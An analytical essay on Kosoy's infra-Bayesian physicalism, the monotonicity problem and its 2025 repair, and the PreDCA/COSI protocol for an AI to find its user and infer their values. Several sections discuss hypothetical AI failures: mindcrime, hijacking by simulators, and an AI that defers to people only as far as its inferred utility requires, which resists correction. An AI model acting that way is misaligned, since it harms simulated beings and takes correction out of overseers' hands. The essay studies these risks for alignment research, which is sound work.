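They thought it most likely that perfect physicalists must obey the principle and that humans are not perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make us so, and people took centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. We might then need a theory of Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe, perhaps one that predicts which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. Kosoy later sketched an AI of this kind, which she called transcartesian. Its hypotheses include a map from physical states to the user's history of actions and observations, and its loss function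 can depend on that history without any monotonicity constraint. The map is a bridge rule, so the AI could come to believe that the user lives in a simulation. Kosoy answers that the user would find the same hypothesis compelling, so the two would at least agree, but this doesn't protect either of them from Mu.

Another possibility was that the formalism is wrong. Kosoy and Appel noted an easy way to avoid the problem, which is to keep only the maximal elements of the bridge transform, meaning those with as little realized as possible. They rejected it because it breaks the refinement property, and they expected that to damage learning.

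They also suggested that a preference for death might really be a belief about the afterlife. An agent has never died before, so if it is open-minded it assigns some probability to surviving death, and may rank death above the worst lives for that reason. This can reproduce the choices of someone who prefers death to torture, but it seems to misdescribe the person, who usually expects nothing after death and prefers it for that reason.

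The last response was to accept the principle. A reader of the post offered some support, speculating that evolution gave us an intense drive to avoid certain kinds of suffering, and that our preference for non-existence is an accidental by-product of it. The reader called the idea "pretty handwave-y". Even if the idea is right about where the preference came from, people might still endorse the preference on reflection.

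Kosoy never claimed to have solved the monotonicity problem. In the 2022 interview she called the principle "the weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. In a review about a year after the post came out, she wrote that the principle's conflict with human preferences was the strongest objection to the theory, and that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

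A critic argued in April 2023 that the problem comes from infra-Bayesianism itself. Suppose that torturing a second perfect copy of someone adds less badness than torturing the first. An agent that assumes the worst about everything unobserved will suppose that countless copies of any possible victim are already suffering inside the quarks. Creating one more suffering copy then adds almost no badness, so the agent will do it to get a child an ice cream. Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. IBP allows that to satisfy the refinement property, which she conjectured to be important for learning, but other infra-Bayesian theories need not. Her reply seems right, since the later repair keeps the worst-case rule and still avoids the monotonicity principle.

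### How bad would the misalignment be?

Kosoy and Appel also asked what would happen if an AI learned its user's values and applied them in monotonic form. They modelled the user's values with a cellular automaton, as in the glider example, and argued that in all probable scenarios the result would be close to what the user wants.

This is partly because the formula compares whole histories, so suffering inside the world that the user cares about still counts against that world. Leaving the suffering out of the region doesn't help, because the agent then assumes the worst about whatever it left out. The AI goes wrong in two kinds of cases. It might have to choose between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but by then something has probably gone badly wrong already. Or it might create several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, and take only the best into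 account. Kosoy and Appel saw little incentive for the AI to do that unless it serves several users. It might then build a separate world for each user, and terrible things might happen to copies of Bob in Alice's world.

They warned that they could easily have missed other failures. A likely one is what alignment researchers call mindcrime, in which an AI runs detailed simulations of people to predict what they will do, and the simulated people suffer. Such a simulation is arguably a disconnected world, in which case a monotonic AI would have no reason to avoid it. Kosoy has also argued that suffering takes up resources the AI could use for something good, but this argument is weak when the simulation is useful to the AI.

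### The 2025 repair

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), with mathematics by Kosoy, proposes a solution to the monotonicity problem. It first defines a computationalist hypothesis as an ultracontribution Θ on pairs (γ, α), where α contains γ. Replacing the computational universes in any contribution in Θ while keeping α fixed, as in the original transform's second condition, must give a contribution that is also in Θ.

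So if Θ allows (1, {1, 2, 3}), it must also allow (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}). An agent can't be sure that 7 × 9 = 63 in a world where nothing depends on the answer. Similarly, if one program's output determines whether another program runs, the world must be running the first program too. But Θ can now imply that a particular program isn't running.

To get such a hypothesis from a description of physics, Ogren and Kosoy use what they call the conservative bridge transform:

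1. Apply the original bridge transform.
2. Keep only the maximal contributions, those that would leave the set if one added any weight or moved any weight to a larger α.
3. Add everything that the replacements described above can produce from them.
4. Add mixtures, limits and smaller contributions, so that the result is an ultracontribution.

In effect, the agent assumes that a program isn't running unless the hypothesis implies that it must be. Every computationalist hypothesis can arise this way.

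Ogren's smallest example has a single physical state and Γ = {1, 2}, which we can read as one program that outputs 1 or 2. Here are the pairs each transform allows when the output is completely unknown and when it is known to be 1.

| Hypothesis | Original transform | Conservative transform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output unknown | (1, {1}), (2, {2}), (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) |
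| Output known to be 1 | (1, {1}) | (1, {1}) |

Suppose the agent wants the program not to run, so its loss is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. Under the original transform, the worst-case loss is 1 in both rows, so the preference has no effect. Under the conservative transform, the worst-case loss is 0 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, so the agent can act on its preference.

The same two rows show the drawback. The hypothesis in the bottom row refines the one above it, since it rules out an output and adds no new possibilities. Ruling out possibilities should never make the worst case worse, yet here the loss rises from 0 to 1. One can defend this particular result, because an agent that knows the answer lives in a world that contains the answer. It is harder to defend the retractions that the refinement property was meant to prevent, such as when a coarse description of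 the world leaves out a screen that displays the program's output.

This is close to the workaround that Kosoy and Appel rejected in 2021. The 2025 version adds the replacements in step 3 and a definition of a valid hypothesis. Mixtures and intersections of valid hypotheses are also valid, and applying the transform again to a valid hypothesis changes nothing. Ogren treats such properties as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

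The monotonicity principle therefore no longer constrains what an agent can value. A selfish agent with several copies can care about all of them, and an agent can avoid mindcrime by using rough estimates in place of detailed simulations. But Kosoy still thinks the principle reflects something true about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't, which limits what anyone could prove about the agent's performance. The new agent can act on a program's absence, but it assumes that absence rather than learning it.

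### What would it mean for such an agent to learn?

The 2021 post predicted that the broken refinement property would spoil learning, but this is hard to test because IBP has no theory of learning. Learning theorists usually measure success by regret, the extra loss an agent suffers because it didn't know the true hypothesis from the start. A set of hypotheses is learnable if some agent's regret becomes negligible in the long run, whichever hypothesis is true. In 2022 Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel hadn't proved any regret bounds for IBP, though she expected simple ones to be within reach. For example, if a harmless experiment would reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known all along. Ogren's post still calls the missing learning theory the biggest hole in IBP. Researchers first have to define regret for a physicalist agent in a way that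 makes learning possible, and then prove bounds on it.

Traps are one obstacle. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two possible environments. In one, a certain first move leads to heaven, with minimal loss forever, and any other move leads to hell. In the other, the outcomes are reversed. No agent can keep its regret low in both, because it gets only one try.

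Kosoy has sketched a definition that avoids traps by having the agent learn only about mathematics, which it does by running computations. Its beliefs about how physics depends on mathematics stay fixed. The agent has three parts. A Simulator runs any program it receives, and a disastrous plan does no harm if it is run only there. A Learner chooses which programs to run, studies the results, and writes a program for a Controller, which deals with the outside world.

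The Learner succeeds if its loss, averaged over training times up to N, exceeds that of the best available policy by at most a small amount that shrinks to zero as N grows. Kosoy scales this allowance by the probability that the agent exists, so the agent can't score well just because most worlds don't contain it. The Learner can choose its experiments at random, since otherwise the worst case would be a world that behaves atypically in exactly the instances the Learner samples. The sketch doesn't include an algorithm that meets this criterion.

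It also ignores the side effects of running computations, including any suffering inside them, because an agent that had to worry about every experiment couldn't experiment freely. Kosoy argues that the Learner is unlikely to become dangerous during training, when it receives no observations from outside, and that designers could let the finished agent modify itself to be safer. Neither point addresses suffering inside the Simulator. Ogren acknowledges the same tension and suggests that an agent might have to disregard mindcrime on a single trusted computer in order to learn. The 2025 repair lets an agent object to running a program, but the agent may have to set that objection aside while it learns.

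## How would PreDCA find its user and learn what the user values?

Kosoy first outlined PreDCA in an online comment in 2022. Under each hypothesis in its prior, the AI would look for its own precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented it from existing. If any of them was clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, the AI would discard the hypothesis, because it probably described a simulation run by someone like Mu. The AI would then pick out the humans among the remaining precursors, infer what they wanted and act on a combination of their wishes.

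The user never sends the AI a reward, so the AI has no reward signal to seize. It learns about the user as it learns about anything else, by working out what kind of universe it is in. The definitions have to be right because the AI has no other source of instructions.

### Which programs are agents?

The AI uses the bridge transform to work out which programs the world runs, but most programs aren't agents. Kosoy wants a test for agency that works on people as well as machines. She told Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI* (2023) that she might use the theory to formalize how an AI could learn values from humans.

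Her 2022 test asks how rarely a random policy does as well as the program's own. Let U be a utility function, which is a loss function with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. For a program G,

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G)]

where π is a random policy and U(π) is the utility that would result if π ran in G's place. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as G, then g is 10. A high g means little if U is contrived, since a table is unbeatable at being exactly the table it is. So Kosoy subtracts K(U), the description length of U, and counts G as an agent if g(G|U) − K(U) is large for some U.

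A critic argued in late 2022 that the list of programs is unreliable, because the bridge transform detects whether the world depends on a program's output, and different programs can have linked outputs. Suppose program P searches for a proof that some axioms are consistent. Program Q simulates a room where a person gets an electric shock if the axioms turn out to be contradictory, and it outputs whether the person screamed. Anyone who knows P's answer also knows Q's, so it is unclear whether a world that runs only P also contains the person in the room.

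Kosoy replied that a person in a room involves far more than one bit. Everything the person does along the way would also be a realized computation, and a computer running only P realizes none of that. This seems right, and it should hold for agents in general, since an agent produces many outputs over its history. But under the theory, any program functionally equivalent to an uploaded human still counts as one, whatever its inner workings.

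The detector would also have to determine the boundary between a person and their environment. A human's inputs might be the light on the retina or the voltages at the edge of the cortex, and an inner monologue might count as output. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says she doesn't know where the boundary would fall. She suspects that the theory would treat some of our mental life as exchanges with an internal computer, on which we run calculations and read the results. An agent's policy would then include some of its thinking as well as its visible behaviour.

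### What does an agent want?

The same score tells the AI which utility function to attribute to an agent:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G)]

The right side equals 2 to the power g(G|U) − K(U), so a utility function is likely if it is simple and the agent is unusually good at serving it. If Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket of mixed produce, "take red things" is a more likely goal than a list of the four items, because it fits about as well and is much shorter.

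One reader objected that the formula might conclude that a person's utility function is "act exactly like this brain". Whether it does depends on how one draws the random policies. Suppose a person makes 5,000 yes-or-no choices, and the shortest program that reproduces them takes 1,000 bits. The contrived goal of choosing exactly like that then also takes about 1,000 bits. Suppose the person's real goal takes 200 bits, and the person serves it well but imperfectly. With invented but plausible values of g for the real goal, the scores might look like this:

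| Random policies | Goal | g | K(U) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All equally likely | Choose exactly like this | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| All equally likely | Real goal | 3,000 | 200 | 2,800 |
| Shorter programs likelier | Choose exactly like this | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Shorter programs likelier | Real goal | 600 | 200 | 400 |

The objection is correct if all policies are equally likely. If shorter programs are more likely, a random policy copies the person with a probability of about 2^(−1,000), and the penalty for the contrived goal's complexity cancels the advantage it gains from fitting the person's behavior perfectly.

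Kosoy's 2023 successor to this measure, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), builds in the same answer. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines it as

g(π) = max over U, M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)]

Here M is a universal machine that fixes the agent's prior beliefs, and the minimum is over all policies π′ that, judged by those beliefs, would maximize U at least as well as π. ADAM is therefore the length of the shortest program that does as well as the agent, minus the length of the description of the agent's goal and beliefs. No program scores much more than its own length, and one can read the score as the number of bits in the program that contribute to its agency. For the contrived goal, the shortest program that does as well is the agent's own, so the score is again about zero.

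A reader pointed out that ADAM may give too low a score to programs that optimize very well by brute force, because such programs can be very short. For example, a program that approximates AIXI by searching for an astronomically long time needs only a general search method, a goal and a compact way of writing a huge number. Kosoy agreed and said she expects ADAM without computational limits to be only a toy model, and a realistic version to account for computing time as well. The flaw probably matters more for recognizing other AIs than for recognizing people, since people are not short programs with unlimited computing time.

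A more serious problem is that several utility functions may fit the same behaviour. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is optimal for two utility functions, in AIXI's sense, then near any given history the two differ only in scale and zero point. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked whether one could change the utility somewhere the agent never goes. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". If the second utility function copies the first but is set to zero after some action the policy never takes, the policy is still optimal for both. Another counterexample uses two functions that both favour a long unbroken run of the same move but are not rescaled versions of each other. Kosoy suggested repairs, and another version of the conjecture may be true.

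The first counterexample is a practical problem for PreDCA. People avoid some courses of action because they would handle them badly, but a more capable assistant might have good reason to take them. People's behaviour is weak evidence of what they value in those situations.

### Which agent is the user?

In the 2022 version, an agent is a precursor of the AI if some policy, had the agent followed it, would have prevented the AI's program from running. An engineer who could have left the server switched off is a precursor. Agents that the AI creates later are not, because their existence depends on the AI's choices. If the AI alters a person, only the person as they were before the change counts as a precursor.

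Under this definition, if a hypothesis implies that the engineer switches the server on, the AI can't tell what would have happened otherwise. Supposing that the engineer didn't switch it on contradicts the hypothesis and leaves only the zero measure. Kosoy suggests also using slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which leave the engineer's choice open.

An AI has many precursors, including the engineer's distant ancestors. Kosoy originally planned to sort them into benign, malign and irrelevant, using their agency scores, computing power and perhaps a rough model of the human brain. She listed this classifier among the proposal's main weaknesses, because she had no concrete plan for building it and it would need knowledge from outside computer science.

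She soon proposed relying on it less by looking for the agent causally closest to the AI. One agent's effect on another is the number of bits of the first agent's choice that would show up in the second's observations if the first acted at random. If the user randomly picks one of two buttons and the AI's camera always shows which, the effect is one bit. IBP can also express causation through the bridge transform. The AI applies the transform once to find out which programs are running, then treats the facts about a chosen group of programs as the physical state and applies the transform again. The result shows which programs control whether that group runs.

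By 2023, PreDCA's main method for finding the user relied on the loop of interaction between the user and the AI. The AI starts up in a room with its user, who can read everything it prints while it watches through a camera. During the AI's early history, this loop is shorter and tighter than its loop with any other agent. The AI counts an agent as the user if the loop is tight enough, and it discards any hypothesis with no user or more than one, so a second person at the keyboard could make it discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy warns that the threshold must be chosen carefully and that the room should contain no other agents, comparing the risk to *The Fly*, the film in which a scientist shares a teleporter with an insect.

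### Could a simulator pass as the user?

Kosoy came to think that the tight loop might make the classifier unnecessary. Her argument relies on what *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which says that two IBP agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Cartesian agents needn't agree. If Alice is far more influential than Bob, she has more reason to think that someone is simulating her, and each of them will imagine simulators interested in their own point of view. But a simulation good enough to fool an IBP agent who watches Bob closely must also run Bob's program, so Bob should take the possibility of a simulation just as seriously. Similarly, any simulation that fools the AI should contain the AI's user, in the right place and still identifiable as the user.

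The critic of the bridge transform objected that a simulator might read the AI's output faster than the simulated human does, and influence the AI through tiny changes to the simulated physics. Its loop with the AI would be tighter than the human's, so the AI would serve the simulator. Kosoy answered that if the simulator and the human both pass the threshold, the AI discards the hypothesis rather than picking the agent with the tightest loop. The critic then asked whether the simulator could push the human below the threshold by adding delays too small for the AI to notice. Kosoy replied that a small delay would leave the human above the threshold, and that the AI's observations will refute the simulation hypothesis unless the simulation reproduces the AI's exchanges with the user.

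Kosoy was more concerned that a simulation might contain only a rough copy of the user, good enough to fool the AI but too crude to register as an agent. The detector might then have to accept rough copies as users. Or perhaps any copy good enough to fool the AI would have to be an agent with similar values. She thinks settling this will take more mathematics.

When the critic doubted that any procedure could exclude so many possible attacks, Kosoy pointed out that cryptographers have protocols that resist every attack within their assumptions. The critic accepted this, and it shows that a wide variety of possible attacks doesn't by itself make a defense impossible. But cryptographers can state precisely what an attacker may do, whereas the agreement conjecture is still informal.

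The critic also worried about rogue optimizers that arise in the machinery for updating hypotheses, where screening the hypotheses wouldn't catch them. Kosoy answered that the AI will use a learning algorithm that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability. Another reader complained that this assumes the hard part of the problem is already solved. The complaint is fair, because the learning-theoretic agenda still has no such algorithm that is efficient for hypotheses rich enough to describe the real world.

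### How would the AI act for its user?

Once the AI has found the user, it pursues the user's goals more effectively than the user could. Kosoy calls this superimitation. The AI infers those goals from the user's past, before it could influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. The theory treats the user as a program, so the AI can also infer from the past what the user would do in situations that never arose, provided it identifies the right program.

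An agent presumably has to be close to perfect for the AI to infer its goals exactly, and a perfect agent needs no help. For any other agent, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the benefit of the AI pursuing them better. The AI therefore needs some advantage over the user. More sensors and more ways to act would help, but Kosoy finds this disappointing as a model of superhuman intelligence. She prefers to give the AI a better computer, so it can run calculations the user can't.

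The AI will usually be unsure which hypothesis is true, and different hypotheses may contain different users. In the simplest version of the protocol, it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, counting only the utility of each hypothesis's own user. Kosoy thinks this is probably not the best method, because a possible user may care about what happens in other hypotheses and have something to trade. She adds a step in which the AI infers each possible user's prior beliefs and bargains on behalf of all of them. It uses the Nash bargaining rule, which maximizes the product of the users' gains over a fallback, in this case the policy chosen by the simplest version.

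Suppose the fallback is worth 0.4 to each of two possible users. A policy worth 0.9 to one and 0.45 to the other scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. A policy worth 0.6 to each scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the AI prefers it even though its total value to the two users is lower.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes that an AI is aligned if it approximately maximizes the expected value of the user's utility function, calculated using the user's beliefs. It uses the user's beliefs because someone deciding whether to switch the AI on can only judge it by what they believe at that point. A superhuman AI can start from the same beliefs and still reach better conclusions, because it has more evidence and computing power.

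The part about beliefs is meant to exclude attacks like Mu's, in which the AI comes to accept a hypothesis that the user would have rejected. To prove that it does, Kosoy would need the agreement conjecture, which applies only if the user is also an IBP agent. She says it is unclear whether people are. It is also unclear how close a person's prior would be to the one that designers give the AI. The difference between the priors would fade with learning if every mistake were reversible, but some mistakes are not.

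### Do people have values for the AI to find?

Many people object that humans are inconsistent and have no utility function. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy replies that we often recognize irrational behaviour as a mistake and change it when someone points it out. She thinks this suggests limited thinking power or noise more than a lack of stable preferences. She also argues that anyone who asks whether an AI is "aligned" or "good" already assumes that people have more or less well-defined values. The Sun has no exact centre of mass either, because it isn't clear which particles belong to it, yet astronomers use the concept without trouble. If people turn out to consist of several agents, or to want different things at different times, she would extend the theory, but only once the simple version had clearly failed.

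That is a good defence of idealizing people, but it doesn't show that this idealization is good enough. The Sun's centre of mass barely moves if we include or leave out a few particles at the edge. Nobody knows whether a person's inferred values are as stable under small changes to the definitions. The failed uniqueness conjecture was an attempt to prove something similar.

The critic of the simulation argument raised a related worry, that the AI might preserve the quirks of our civilization. Human behaviour contains so many systematic biases that, even under a very capable theory, some of them could be mistaken for values, and the AI would then impose them on the future. Kosoy doesn't consider such lock-in a meaningful concern, because if the user wants later generations to make their own choices, that wish is part of the user's utility function and the AI will respect it.

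Her reply covers values that the AI infers correctly, but not biases that it mistakes for values. Such an error could be hard to correct because, as Kosoy acknowledged in 2022, an AI that is confident it has identified the right people defers to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires. She suggested that good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger, and that designers could add a rule against catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance.

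### Who should decide when it is ready?

Kosoy renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation in 2023 and later Computational Superimitation (COSI). She and Appel now work as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal for money to hire a third researcher, Kosoy put CORAL's spending over the previous year at about $400,000. Its funders included MIRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The group works mainly on the general theory of agents, and Kosoy mentions superimitation in the appeal as one candidate for an alignment protocol.

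COSI is still an informal specification of what an AI should optimize, and no algorithm exists for carrying it out. Kosoy plans to turn it into a rigorous toy model, then replace the toy assumptions with realistic ones before building anything.

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, an essay that was online by May 2026, raises the question of who would judge whether it was ready. According to the essay, COSI rests on a set of assumptions that very few people understand well enough to question. The essay expresses the hope that Kosoy and Appel will not decide on their own that they have specified alignment properly and then try to build a superintelligent AI. Kosoy, speaking for herself and CORAL but not necessarily for Appel, replied that she does hope to build one on COSI or a descendant of it, once four conditions hold:

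1. The theory is much more developed.
2. Researchers have tested its assumptions in theory, by reducing them to a simple core, studying their consequences in detail and connecting them with physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
3. Researchers have tested the assumptions in practice, by building small versions and examining them with tools that also come from the theory.
4. Waiting for stronger evidence is not feasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to agree to a pause.

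Kosoy said CORAL welcomes thoughtful criticism and will support a global moratorium that would also bind CORAL. Without one, she won't promise to wait for an academic consensus she expects never to come. The conditions are demanding, and COSI is far from meeting the first three. But they don't give anyone outside CORAL authority to decide when they have been met, so they only partly address the essay's concern. Under the last condition, CORAL would also have to judge how close its rivals are, at a time when it would be under great pressure to act.
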